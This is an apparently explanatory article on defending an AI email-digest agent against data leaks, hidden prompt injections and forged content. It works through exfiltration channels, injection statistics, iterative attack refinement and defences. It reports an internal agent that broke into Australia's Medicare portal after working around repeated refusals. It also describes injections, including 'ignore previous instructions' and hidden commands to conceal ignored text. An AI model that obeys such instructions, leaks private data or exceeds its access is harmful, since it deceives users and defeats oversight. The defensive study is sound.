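Suppose an agent can request any address up to 2,000 characters long, and each character is one of 64 (the upper- and lower-case letters, the ten digits and two symbols). Since 64 = 2⁶, each character carries 6 bits, and a full-length address carries 2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits. At 8 bits per character of ordinary text, one request could carry 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, which is enough for a short email.

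A developer can instead restrict the agent to a list of approved addresses, so that it can't write text into an address. But its choice of address still carries information. If there are *N* addresses and the attacker can see which one the agent requests, each request carries log₂ *N* bits, and a secret of *B* bits needs

*r* = *B* / log₂ *N*

requests, rounded up. With 1,024 addresses, each request carries 10 bits, so 13 requests are enough for a 128-bit key of the kind that protects encrypted data. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, and needs only two.

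| Addresses the agent can choose from | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any address of 2,000 characters | 12,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 approved addresses | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| 36 approved addresses, one for each letter and digit | 5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| 2 approved addresses | 1 | 20 | 128 |

The attacker has to see the requests, so a list containing only sites that the attacker can't monitor is much safer. The figures in the table also depend on the agent being able to request an address more than once and on the requests arriving in order. Embrace The Red suggests preventing repeat visits within a session, or saving each page for a few minutes so that a second visit sends no request. With 36 addresses, this greatly reduces how much data can leak. If the order is lost as well, the attacker learns only which of the 36 addresses the agent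 opened, at most 36 bits.

Barring the agent from requesting the same address twice does very little when there are 1,024 addresses, because so many remain unused. The agent can still send the 128-bit key in 13 requests if they arrive in order and in 19 if they don't. Limiting the total number of requests per run would help more.

Private data can leak through web requests when the model chooses what to fetch after reading that data. If ordinary code instead fetches the same five pages every morning, whatever the emails contain, the requests reveal nothing about the inbox. Only one set of requests is possible, so it carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information.

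### Closing the routes

The simplest defence against image leaks is to display the digest as plain text. If the digest needs formatting, the developer can block remote images, but the block must cover every program that shows the digest. OpenAI began checking image addresses in ChatGPT in December 2023, and Rehberger later found that the company had left the check out of the macOS and iOS apps. The block must also cover any trusted service that fetches images on someone else's behalf, as Teams and Bing did.

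Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. In a digest, removing links makes it harder to check an item against its source, and Campbell considers such checks important. The developer could instead let the model cite a source by number and have ordinary code insert the address from the list of retrieved sources. The user could still click a link, but the model could not write private text into it.

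An allowlist, which permits requests only to named sites, needs continual maintenance. Willison describes a leak called ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce, where the attacker's instructions arrived through a web form for sales enquiries. Salesforce allowed images only from listed domains, but the registration of one had expired. The researchers registered that domain themselves and received customers' details there. The default allowlist in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service for recording incoming requests, so an attacker could open a page there and read whatever the agent sent to it.

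Even a carefully maintained list of trusted sites can fail, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI notes that a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's, so software has to check every redirect. It also says that a strict list produces frequent false alarms, and that people can get used to clicking through warnings without thinking.

OpenAI checks the exact address, not just the site. It runs a crawler, a program that records public web addresses without access to users' conversations or accounts. If the crawler has already recorded an address, ChatGPT can open it automatically, because an address that was public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning. OpenAI calls this protection Safe Url and says it also covers searches and page visits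 in deep research.

The check moves an attacker from the first row of the table to one of the rows below. Embrace The Red points out that an established blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that an attacker could use thousands of pages to send more data at a time. An earlier OpenAI restriction failed in a similar way. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, Radware got around the restrictions that followed ShadowLeak with an attack called ZombieAgent, which sent data one character at a time through a set of prepared addresses. OpenAI then tightened its rules for opening links in emails, and one of the conditions is that the link appears in a well-known public index.

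The check also suits a chat better than a scheduled digest. A user in a chat can respond to a warning, but there may be nobody at the screen when an agent runs at 6 a.m., so the agent has to skip the page. Many newsletters give each subscriber a personal tracking link, which a public crawler is unlikely to have seen, so an agent like Campbell's would miss some of the linked articles.

Anthropic uses a looser rule for Claude's web-fetch tool. Claude can open an address that has already appeared in the conversation, but not one it has composed. Willison considers this ban the most useful part of the rule because most of these attacks depend on composed addresses. But developers often paste untrusted text into the user's message, and the tool accepts addresses from there, so an attacker could supply 36 links in an email and have the model reveal private data through the links it chooses to open.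 Anthropic also lets developers restrict the tool to named sites, and advises against using it where untrusted content and sensitive data are together.

Another option is to separate the agent that reads private data from the one that reads the web. For the clerk, one agent would read the inbox with no network access and a display that loads nothing, while another would read web pages with no access to the inbox. An attacker who hijacked either agent could not leak the emails, because the only agent able to read them would have no way to send them out.

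Information can safely flow from the web agent to the inbox agent as long as the inbox agent and its display remain cut off from the outside, but it can't safely flow the other way. If the inbox agent asks the web agent to look up a company mentioned in a confidential email, that request may reveal a planned acquisition. The web agent must therefore work from topics the user has set in advance, so the digest can no longer add background to newly arrived emails.

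Reddy and Gujral say that strictly separating external text within the prompt could have blocked EchoLeak, but the markers they propose work only if the model follows them. Radware recommends stripping hidden text from emails, though it considers this insufficient on its own. It also recommends monitoring whether the agent's actions match the user's request, but it has a commercial interest in this recommendation because it sells protection for agents.

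### When reading is itself the harm

Private data can reach the wrong place without an attacker or an outgoing request. In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft Copilot let it summarise emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders that were labelled confidential and that the organisation's data protection policies should have excluded. Microsoft has since fixed the fault, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*.

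For a time, Copilot read confidential emails despite the label the organisation was relying on to prevent this. The emails were in the user's own folders, so the fault did not in itself show them to a stranger. But it put confidential text into a system the organisation had decided to keep it out of, and a user could then paste the summary elsewhere without the label. An injected instruction could also have directed Copilot to that text.

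In other cases, the permissions work as designed but are too broad. Microsoft says Copilot can only use data that the user is already allowed to see. But over the years, companies accumulate old sharing settings, public links and large groups with access to too many files. An employee might never find a restructuring plan in a forgotten folder, but an assistant that searches every permitted file can find it in seconds. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says that companies relied on the difficulty of finding such files to deter curious employees, and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Bargury reports many such exposures but doesn't name the companies.

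An agent can also go beyond its permissions while doing research. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents from the Australian parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

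The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records, other personal information or passwords. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more concerned that the agent had worked around repeated refusals.

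OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it the next day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay and wanted to know why government systems had not detected the breach.

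The agent in the Medicare breach was not strictly read-only, since it created a file on the server. But nobody had asked it to change anything, and no attacker had planted instructions for it. It did the damage by sending requests to a website, which is also how an agent reads pages. The server's software determines what a request does, and a badly designed server can treat one as a command. Even opening an ordinary "confirm" or "unsubscribe" link can change something. A fetch tool that accepts only published page addresses would have made the breach much harder. A filter for injected instructions would not have helped, because there were none to detect.

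### Giving the agent less to read

Reducing what an agent can read also reduces what it can leak, including by routes that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose the clerk's mailbox holds 50,000 emails and the digest needs the 40 that arrived since yesterday. If ordinary code fetches those 40 and the model has no search tool, a hijacked model can leak only those 40. This would have weakened ShadowLeak and SearchLeak, which both made the assistant search for something valuable. The mail provider may not let the developer limit access to a single folder, but a small program can copy the new emails to a separate store, and the developer can give the agent access only to that. For newsletters, the user can subscribe with a separate address.

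The same program can leave out emails that don't belong in a morning digest, especially password resets and login codes. A filter on senders and subject lines will miss some. Leaving out everything from the last hour would also help with codes that expire within minutes.

Willison describes a coding assistant whose credential was far too broad. The assistant read customers' support tickets from a database on Supabase, a hosting service, and the credential let it bypass all the rules about which rows it could see. A customer could write a ticket telling the assistant to copy secret access tokens from another table into the same ticket, where the customer could read them. Supabase recommends a read-only mode limited to one project. Read-only access closes this leak because the assistant had to write to the database to expose the tokens. A credential limited to the tickets table would also have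 kept the tokens out of reach, even if the assistant had another way to send them.

Developers can also separate access by source. A digest agent for email, calendar and documents could have three credentials and process each source in its own session, so that instructions in an email never appear alongside the documents. The developer can also summarise each email in a separate model call, which leaves a hijacked model with only the attacker's own email to leak, but 40 emails then need 40 calls instead of one. A model still has to choose the items for the digest, and it receives all the summaries together. The summaries contain less private detail than the emails, but the summary of the attacker's email may still carry the attacker's instructions.

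Short-lived credentials protect against a thief who copies one and uses it later. A token that works for 10 minutes each morning is usable for less than 1% of the day. But it doesn't protect against a model being hijacked during those 10 minutes, when the agent needs the access. The software should also keep the token out of the prompt and attach it to requests itself, so that the model has no token to leak. When a coding agent has to see credentials, Willison recommends using ones for test accounts with strict spending limits.

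Bargury doubts that restricting access can be the main defence, comparing it to a game of "Whac-a-Mole". Bargury would rather assume that agents will find sensitive data and focus on detecting quickly when they do. This approach is reasonable for an assistant that searches a whole company, where nobody can review every file's permissions. A digest agent has a short, stable list of sources, so its access is much easier to restrict. Detection is also less useful when one request can carry 250 words, because the data may be gone before anyone sees the alert.

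## How hidden instructions change a summary

An attacker who can't get data out of a digest agent may still change the contents of its digest. This attack needs only an instruction that the model follows while it writes, without any web request, image or link. In the clerk's digest, the instruction might make the model add a request to update a supplier's bank details, or leave out the real supplier's warning about a fraud.

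### Hiding places in web pages

A web page comes with a lot of text that a browser never displays. The server sends headers, which are short technical lines about the response, before the page itself. The HTML can include comments that developers leave for one another, metadata such as the description in a link preview, and structured data that describes the page to search engines. An author can put an instruction in any of these, or put it in the ordinary text and hide it with styling, for instance by setting the font size to zero, matching its colour to the background, or placing another element on top.

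*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how common this is. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), using about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". Tutorials and news articles use the same phrases, so the researchers reviewed the matches and kept only text that worked as an instruction to an AI system. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines on the internet, raised the total to 15,387 injections.

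Just over half of these injections were in headers, mostly in invented fields such as "X-AI". Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, 1,996 in structured data, 675 in comments and 221 in metadata. A visitor would not see about 87% of the injections. In the page elements, the most common ways of hiding text were low contrast with the background (2,397 cases), another element on top (1,860) and a position outside the visible part of the page (1,802), and many injections combined several methods. Some of the low-contrast text was probably hard to read rather than invisible, because the researchers used the contrast threshold that accessibility guidelines set for legible text.

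Website operators had written 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl, and few of the people behind the injections seem to have been criminals. The most common targets were crawlers and other programs that collect pages in bulk, and the most common wording told the model to return random numbers. Only 1,521 of the 15,387 injections were meant to improve someone's reputation, for example by declaring a page the authoritative source on its subject, and 13 were meant to obtain secrets. But an instruction meant to annoy a crawler can also spoil a digest if the agent follows a link to the page containing it.

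The counts are a minimum because the search could miss injections in other languages, in unfamiliar wording or in images, and could not find pages that show their instructions only to AI agents.

### From hidden text to the agent's own words

Suppose the attacker's email to the clerk contains a polite note about an invoice, followed by an instruction in text of size zero. The clerk's mail program applies the styling, so the clerk doesn't see the instruction. The digest agent's converter removes the styling but keeps the words, so the instruction appears after the sign-off like any other sentence. In the original HTML, the model could at least have seen the zero font size, but the plain text gives no sign that the sender hid the sentence from the clerk.

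If the hidden instruction takes effect, the attacker's sentence becomes the most likely continuation as the model writes the summary. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose internal workings researchers can inspect. It measured attention, the weight the model gives each earlier token when processing a new one. In the model's middle and later layers, successful injections drew much more attention than failed ones. Directly altering the attention gave evidence that it helps determine whether an injection succeeds. The model also behaved as if it had a threshold, since it was confident when it clearly obeyed or clearly refused and uncertain only in borderline cases.

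A careful summary of a suspicious email would read "The sender claims that your password has been stolen". An attacker can inject an instruction to leave out "The sender claims that", so that the summary presents the claim as fact. The model writes every line of a digest in much the same style, and the program displays them all in the same panel and typeface, so the user can't tell that one line came almost word for word from a stranger.

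### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had found could change a summary. They randomly picked 100 distinct injections, took a page containing each one, and had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every output. The models ranged from a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

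| Page format | What the model receives | Runs that obeyed the injection | Runs that failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The page's words without markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The full markup, including comments and styling | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The HTML plus the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

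The injections succeeded in 81 runs, or 1.6% of the total. Small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, followed the injected instructions 8.0% of the time on plain text, while the other groups did so between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time. Khodayari and colleagues think structure helps because the markup shows the model where the text was hidden.

The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some runs failed. These formats are much longer than plain text, and some pages did not fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The model then produced no usable summary, and the run counted as an unsuccessful injection. But leaving out the failed runs only raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, and the rate for raw responses stays below 0.4%. The correction could be larger for small models, which failed most often.

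The 3.9% figure for plain text may be too low for a different reason. Converting a page to plain text drops the headers and usually the comments, so some of the 100 injections may never have reached the models in that format. If so, the injections that did reach them worked at a higher rate.

For a developer, the snapshot looks like the best compromise in this test. It led to far fewer obeyed injections than plain text and far fewer failures than HTML. But it requires running a browser for every page, which is slower than stripping out the markup.

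Larger models did not always do better. Those with at least 70 billion parameters followed the hidden instructions 1.2% of the time across all formats, compared with 0.6% for medium-sized models and for the two closed models, whose sizes are not public. These rates are based on only 14, 12 and five cases respectively, so the differences could easily be due to chance or to the particular models in each group.

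The closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, and the small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model recognised the malicious instruction and still obeyed it, for example by switching to German or by returning the requested output alongside a warning. A warning is just more text that the model generates. The injected instruction stayed in the prompt and could still affect the remaining tokens, and the software had no code to discard a summary that contained a warning.

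### Fake warnings and altered summaries in email

Researchers have shown more harmful uses of the same trick in email. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. The attacker's email ended with an instruction in white text of size zero, inside a tag labelled "Admin". When the user clicked "Summarize this email" in Gmail, Gemini's summary included a warning that the user's Gmail password had been compromised and a phone number to call, which in a real attack would have reached the attacker.

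The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to flag. Figueroa thinks Gemini gave the instruction a higher priority because of the "Admin" tag, which any sender can type.

Google responded that it trains its models against simulated attacks of this kind, according to IT Brew's *In summary* (2025). It had also published a list of other protections, including reminders around the email for the model to stick to the user's task. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) adds that Gemini removes suspicious links from summaries. Removing links would not have stopped this attack, which used a phone number. Johnivan's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries* (2025) notes that Google had reportedly not finished introducing some of its protections. Neither Google nor 0DIN had seen a verified attack on a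 real user.

Kev Breen of the security firm Immersive showed the attack still working on 15 July, five days after 0DIN published it. By then, Gemini's output began with a note that the email's signature contained a hidden warning. As in the six runs above, the model detected the hidden text but still repeated the false message.

Immersive's *Weaponizing LLMs* (2025) describes a related attack in which text hidden in an email's HTML made an AI assistant reconstruct a malicious link and show it to the user. Mail scanners, which look for known bad links and senders with poor reputations, missed the attack. Scanning incoming email therefore doesn't guarantee that summaries of it are safe.

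Hidden text can also replace the entire content of a summary. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test by the security firm Forcepoint on a summariser with no added defences. According to ReversingLabs, another security firm, the recipient would have seen 537 of the email's 1,009 characters. The other 472 included instructions for the model to ignore the visible text, summarise the hidden text instead, and mention neither the instructions nor the ignored text. The summaries contained only the attacker's information and gave no hint that it conflicted with the visible text. The only clue in the email was some extra white space before the sign-off.

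This test is close to a worst case because the summariser had no protection and the email was so short that the hidden text made up nearly half of it. A commercial product should do better, but the test shows how the model behaves without safeguards.

The same product can also behave differently depending on where the user opens it. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security firm Permiso, reports tests in early 2026 of three ways to summarise an email with Microsoft Copilot: the "Summarize" button in Outlook, the chat pane in Outlook, and Copilot in Teams. Copilot detected a short email with an obvious instruction and refused to summarise it. When the researchers put the instruction at the end of a longer, more natural email, the Outlook button produced a normal summary, and the chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused to respond. Teams produced a normal summary but added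 the attacker's text at the end.

The pattern had exceptions. The Outlook button sometimes included fragments of the injected text, and the chat pane obeyed in some email programs. Permiso gives no success rates, so the tests can't show how much safer one interface was than another. They do show that testing one Copilot interface reveals little about the others. In another test, Copilot added a convincing security alert with a link. In some cases it also put recent internal messages into the link, a form of the data theft already described.

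Permiso reported the problem to Microsoft on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft finished distributing the fixes on 11 March and published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 the next day. It had traced part of the problem to how certain email programs displayed content and handled links.

Criminals have since begun to use hidden instructions too. In October 2026, the security firm Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their AI assistants, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The email looked internal because its sender and recipient addresses were the same, and it came from a public-sector domain with a good reputation. It asked the recipient to open a password-protected attachment, which mail scanners can't easily inspect. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden instructions could make the assistant describe it as legitimate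 or urgent.

In another Barracuda example, very close to the clerk's situation, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority action that changed a supplier's payment details. The senders hid such instructions using HTML comments, styling that made text invisible, Base64 (the encoding used in ShadowLeak) and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen.

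Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the coverage reports no case of an assistant obeying the hidden instructions. Steve Wilson, co-chair of an AI security project at the security non-profit OWASP, told ReversingLabs that he had not seen this become a routine, large-scale form of email attack. The evidence shows that attackers are trying the technique and that it has worked in tests, but not how many people have lost money to it.

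### Attackers who can practise

The 3.9% rate for plain text is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. Most injections on the web are fixed sentences that site owners copied from one another, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. Almost all simply tell the model to drop its current task. The site owners had little reason to check whether the wording worked on a particular model, and many of them wanted nonsense output, which a model can easily recognise as unrelated to a summary. An attacker trying to redirect a supplier's payments would write a more plausible instruction and test it first.

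*IterInject* measured how much it helps an attacker to test and revise a hidden instruction. The attack first disguises the instruction, for example as a system message or a step for recovering from an error. The initial disguises drew on 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues had taken from submissions to a large public exercise in attacking AI agents. After each attempt, a program records whether the agent carried out all or part of the attacker's request, detected it or ignored it, and explains why. A language model uses this record to write the next version.

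Chen and colleagues tested the method on four models from 2026 and two sets of simulated tasks, *AgentDojo* and *InjecAgent*. The table gives the attack success rates for the fixed injections supplied with each set and the refined ones.

| Model | *AgentDojo*, fixed | *AgentDojo*, refined | *InjecAgent*, fixed | *InjecAgent*, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
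| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 64.5% |

On *InjecAgent*, testing with fixed injections alone would have made all four models look fairly safe. The refined attacks needed an average of only 2.7 rounds of revision per target on Qwen3.5-27B. On that model, revision alone raised the success rate for harmful actions from zero to 18.3%, good disguises alone raised it to 24.2%, and both together raised it to 66.7%.

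These rates measure how often an agent used its tools as the attacker wanted, so they don't translate directly into rates for altered summaries. A false line in a digest may be easier to obtain, because the model only has to write text, which it is already doing. Within *AgentDojo*, attacks succeeded more often in banking and messaging tasks than in travel and office tasks, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacker's requests in banking and messaging tasks looked more like ordinary ones. An instruction to mention in a digest that the supplier's details have changed also looks very ordinary.

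The method also lets the attacker see how the agent reacts, whereas the clerk's attacker never sees the digest. But the clerk's attacker could subscribe to the same product, test different versions of the email on their own inbox and send the clerk the one that worked best. This would lose some of the advantage, because the clerk's instructions and other emails would differ from the attacker's.

Chen and colleagues also reached five of nine targets in Claude Code. They ran it with MiniMax-M2.1 instead of an Anthropic model, so the result mainly concerns MiniMax's model and the software around it.

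Claude did far better in the test that accompanied Anthropic's Auto Mode announcement, where none of Trajectory Labs' 720 injections succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. More importantly, the test provides little evidence of how often Claude would put an attacker's claim in a summary, because a digest agent that writes a false sentence makes no tool call for Auto Mode's classifier to block.

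### Removing hidden text

The most direct defence against hidden instructions is to remove them before the model reads the email or page. Ordinary code can delete comments, text of size zero and zero-width characters. It can also render the content as a browser would and keep only what a person could see. Wilson points out that it is hard to decide whether a sentence is an attack, but much easier to notice that an email contains a lot of text its recipient can't see.

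Removing hidden text takes little away from users, who would never have read it. Image descriptions are one exception, because screen readers read them aloud to blind users. A description can be the only usable account of a chart, but Khodayari and colleagues found an injection in one, so a developer has to either drop these descriptions or accept some risk.

Hidden text is also common enough that its presence doesn't prove an injection. Newsletters often hide a line of preview text for the inbox. Spammers hide much more to make their emails look harmless to filters. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda had found more than a million phishing emails that did this. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes one such email that contained an entire romance novel in tiny type, apparently to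 mislead AI-based filters, though the researchers who found it had not seen the trick work. A digest agent doesn't need the novel, and removing it would also save space in the context window.

An attacker can avoid this defence by making the instruction visible. Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, suggested to IT Brew that an attacker could use grey text instead of white, or put a plainly visible command somewhere in a 20-page email. A filter can be set to catch faint text, but it can't remove the visible command without also removing what the user wanted summarised. However, the attacker risks the recipient opening the email and seeing the instruction.

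Figueroa also suggests adding a line to the prompt that tells the model to ignore any text styled to be invisible. This can only work if the model receives the styling. If the converter has reduced the email to plain text, that text doesn't show which words were invisible, so the cleaning has to happen before or during the conversion.

### Marking, detectors and training

A developer can leave the text in place and mark it as untrusted. Chen and colleagues tested this and two other defences that don't depend on withholding tools on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Special markers around retrieved content lowered the success rate of the fixed attacks from 32.9% to 15.3%, and that of the refined attacks from 47.8% to 18.8%. Repeating the user's request after each piece of retrieved content lowered the rates to 12.7% and 14.9%. These measures take little effort to add and clearly help, but an attack that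 works about one time in six is still worth an attacker's effort to send an email.

A detector of injected text did much better, at 3.3% for the fixed attacks and 4.1% for the refined ones. However, Chen and colleagues say the refined attacks carried over to defended agents, which suggests that the attacks had not been refined against the detector. In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues let an attack adapt to the defence, and it got past a detector 28.0% of the time. Commercial detectors also have trouble with natural wording. Permiso's longer email worked where the short one had failed, and Reddy and Gujral describe how the EchoLeak email evaded Microsoft's classifier by addressing its human recipient.

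Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. Across 124,000 web pages, it would raise about 1,240 false alarms, though on average only about one page would contain an injection that Khodayari and colleagues could find. It would also wrongly flag one of the clerk's 45 daily items about every two days. If the software dropped flagged emails, the clerk would miss a real message two or three times a week.

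Google says that when Gemini in Workspace finds malicious content, it warns the user and may leave out that content or use none of the user's content at all. Refusing to summarise a single suspicious email is reasonable, but if an agent refused to produce a digest of 40 emails because one was suspicious, a stranger could block the digest by sending one obvious injection. It would be better for the software to leave out the flagged email and have ordinary code list its sender and subject as omitted, so that the clerk knows to look at it.

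Training makes the model less likely to obey hidden instructions. Like markers and a repeated request, it also applies to visible instructions and doesn't remove content. The *IterInject* results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, since the refined *AgentDojo* attacks succeeded almost three times as often on DeepSeek-V4-Flash as on GLM-5.1. But a third of the refined *InjecAgent* attacks succeeded even on GLM-5.1, which had resisted all of the fixed ones. Developers comparing models should therefore check whether the attackers in a published test could revise their attempts.

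Chen and colleagues propose going further by reducing the model's attention to untrusted text while it runs. This could suit an agent that needs one fact from a web page. It would suit an email digest agent less well, because nearly everything that agent summarises is untrusted, and reducing the model's attention to the emails would probably make the digest worse.

The software can also check the finished summary. Figueroa recommends looking for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, but an accounts inbox is full of genuine phone numbers and urgent requests. A narrower rule would compare every phone and account number in the digest with the visible text of the email it came from, and flag any number that appears only in hidden text. This rule would have caught the fake Gemini warning, but it would miss a false account number that the attacker wrote in the visible text.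 That is one reason Barracuda also recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details. Approval only helps if the approver checks with the supplier through a known phone number, since the false number may have come from the digest.

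## How false content enters a summary without any instruction

A digest agent can mislead the user while doing its job correctly. A hidden instruction takes effect when the model follows it instead of summarising, but if an attacker's email contains only a false statement, the model can mislead the user just by repeating it.

Researchers often grade summaries on faithfulness, the degree to which the sources support the summary's claims. The item "Supplier's bank details have changed" would receive the highest score because the attacker's email supports it. Comparing the digest with the email can't reveal that the claim is false, because the email contains the same false claim.

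An agent can obey planted instructions without repeating false facts, and vice versa. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a provider that planted instructions telling a personal assistant to favour its product or service, but changed no facts about any of the options. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models, including GPT-5, played the users. The share of simulated users who chose the provider's option rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. Checking the facts would not have stopped this attack, but a detector of planted instructions might have.

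Defences against injected instructions don't help with the clerk's email, because it contains none. A detector that looks for text trying to direct the model has nothing to find. Markers that label the email as data change nothing, because the model already treats it as data. Training a model to ignore strangers' commands has no effect either.

### Forcepoint's forged email thread

Forcepoint's August 2026 test combined hidden text with a command to the model, so Gibney could not tell whether either would have worked alone. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a second test, published on 28 September, in which forged content in an email thread changed the summary with no hidden text and no command. The fullest account, *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), is in Japanese.

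The genuine part of the test email mentioned a supplier review on 24 August 2026 and an unpaid invoice for €8,650. The researchers then added text to the same email that looked like a second message, with its own From, To, Date and Subject lines. This text gave the date of the review as 3 September and the invoice amount as €46,200.

The forged message was placed in plain view, after 30 blank lines, or hidden, and each version was tested with and without an explicit command to the AI. The AI summarised each of the six resulting emails ten times. All 60 summaries contained the false amount and the false date, including the ten from the email with the message in plain view and no command.

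The changes in presentation and wording affected only how much true information survived. In the three versions with a command, the summaries omitted all four of the true facts the researchers tracked. Without a command, 30 blank lines were enough to remove half of the correct information, according to 三村. A user who sees both €8,650 and €46,200 can notice the contradiction, so an attacker still gains something by adding a command, although a detector can then look for that command.

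According to Forcepoint, the forged header lines led the model to treat the second message as newer. Preferring the later message is usually right, because people correct dates and amounts in follow-up emails. The forged header contains no wording that a filter for commands could catch, even if it loosely "instructs" the model. A person who believed the thread would also have reported €46,200.

The 60 out of 60 result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so ten runs on one email are close to one run repeated. The test therefore amounts to roughly six observations of a single invented thread. It also used one mail program and a summariser with no protections, and 三村 cautions against treating the result as a flaw in a particular product.

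A developer can make this forgery harder. Mail software receives an email's real headers separately from its body, so ordinary code can keep them apart in the prompt, as Gibney recommended after the August test. The code can then label the whole body as text from the one real sender. It can also search the clerk's mailbox for each earlier message in the thread that the clerk supposedly sent or received.

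That search fails when the invented conversation is between other people, as in a real fraud described in Sublime Security's *Fake W-9 leaves evidence of multiple financial fraud attacks*. The attacker forged a thread of four messages in which a supposed ServiceNow executive sent an invoice, an employee of the target company confirmed that it was expected, ServiceNow complained that it was missing, and the employee approved it. The clues were a lookalike domain, with "inc" added to the company's name, and the lack of timestamps in the thread. A digest could easily reduce the thread to "ServiceNow's overdue invoice has been approved" and omit both clues.

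### How an attacker gets a source chosen

An attacker using email only has to get a message into the inbox and make it seem important enough for the digest. An attacker using a web page also has to get the agent to open it. If the agent follows a fixed list of sites, the attacker needs to get text onto one of those sites or a page they link to. If the agent searches, the attacker can try to influence the results.

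Many retrieval systems turn the query and each stored text into lists of numbers, then give the model the few texts whose numbers are most similar to the query's. A planted text therefore has to resemble the query closely enough to be retrieved, and then has to lead the model to give the false answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 paper by Zou and colleagues, each planted text began with the question that the attacker expected a user to ask, followed by a passage supporting a false answer. Five such texts per question, in a database of millions, produced the false answer about 90% of the time. The system retrieved five texts by default, so all five could be planted.

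The attacker in that experiment knew the question and could write to the database. The question is fairly easy to guess if a digest agent searches for the same topics every morning, but getting five pages to the top of a commercial search engine's results is much harder than adding five texts to a database. But a company can inspect its own database and delete planted texts, while a developer who relies on web search controls neither the pages nor their ranking.

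Unreliable sources also appear in search results without an attack. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) sampled 8,933 top-ranked results for realistic queries and found that 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. If each result independently had a 4.3% chance of coming from such a site, a search returning five results would include at least one unreliable result about 20% of the time.

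New information is especially easy to fake because a digest agent is supposed to prefer it, few other sources have covered it yet, and the model can't compare it with anything from its training. An attacker can also choose a date, as Forcepoint's researchers did.

Imitating an authority is easy in email. ActiveFence's *Your AI Just Got Catphished* points out that the sender can set a display name, such as "John Doe", to anything. A more patient attacker takes over a real account. Geronikolou (2024), in *Thread Hijacking*, describes attackers who watch the conversations in a stolen mailbox and then reply within them, so the false reply comes from a genuine address and follows genuine messages.

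### SafeSearch: one bad page among five good ones

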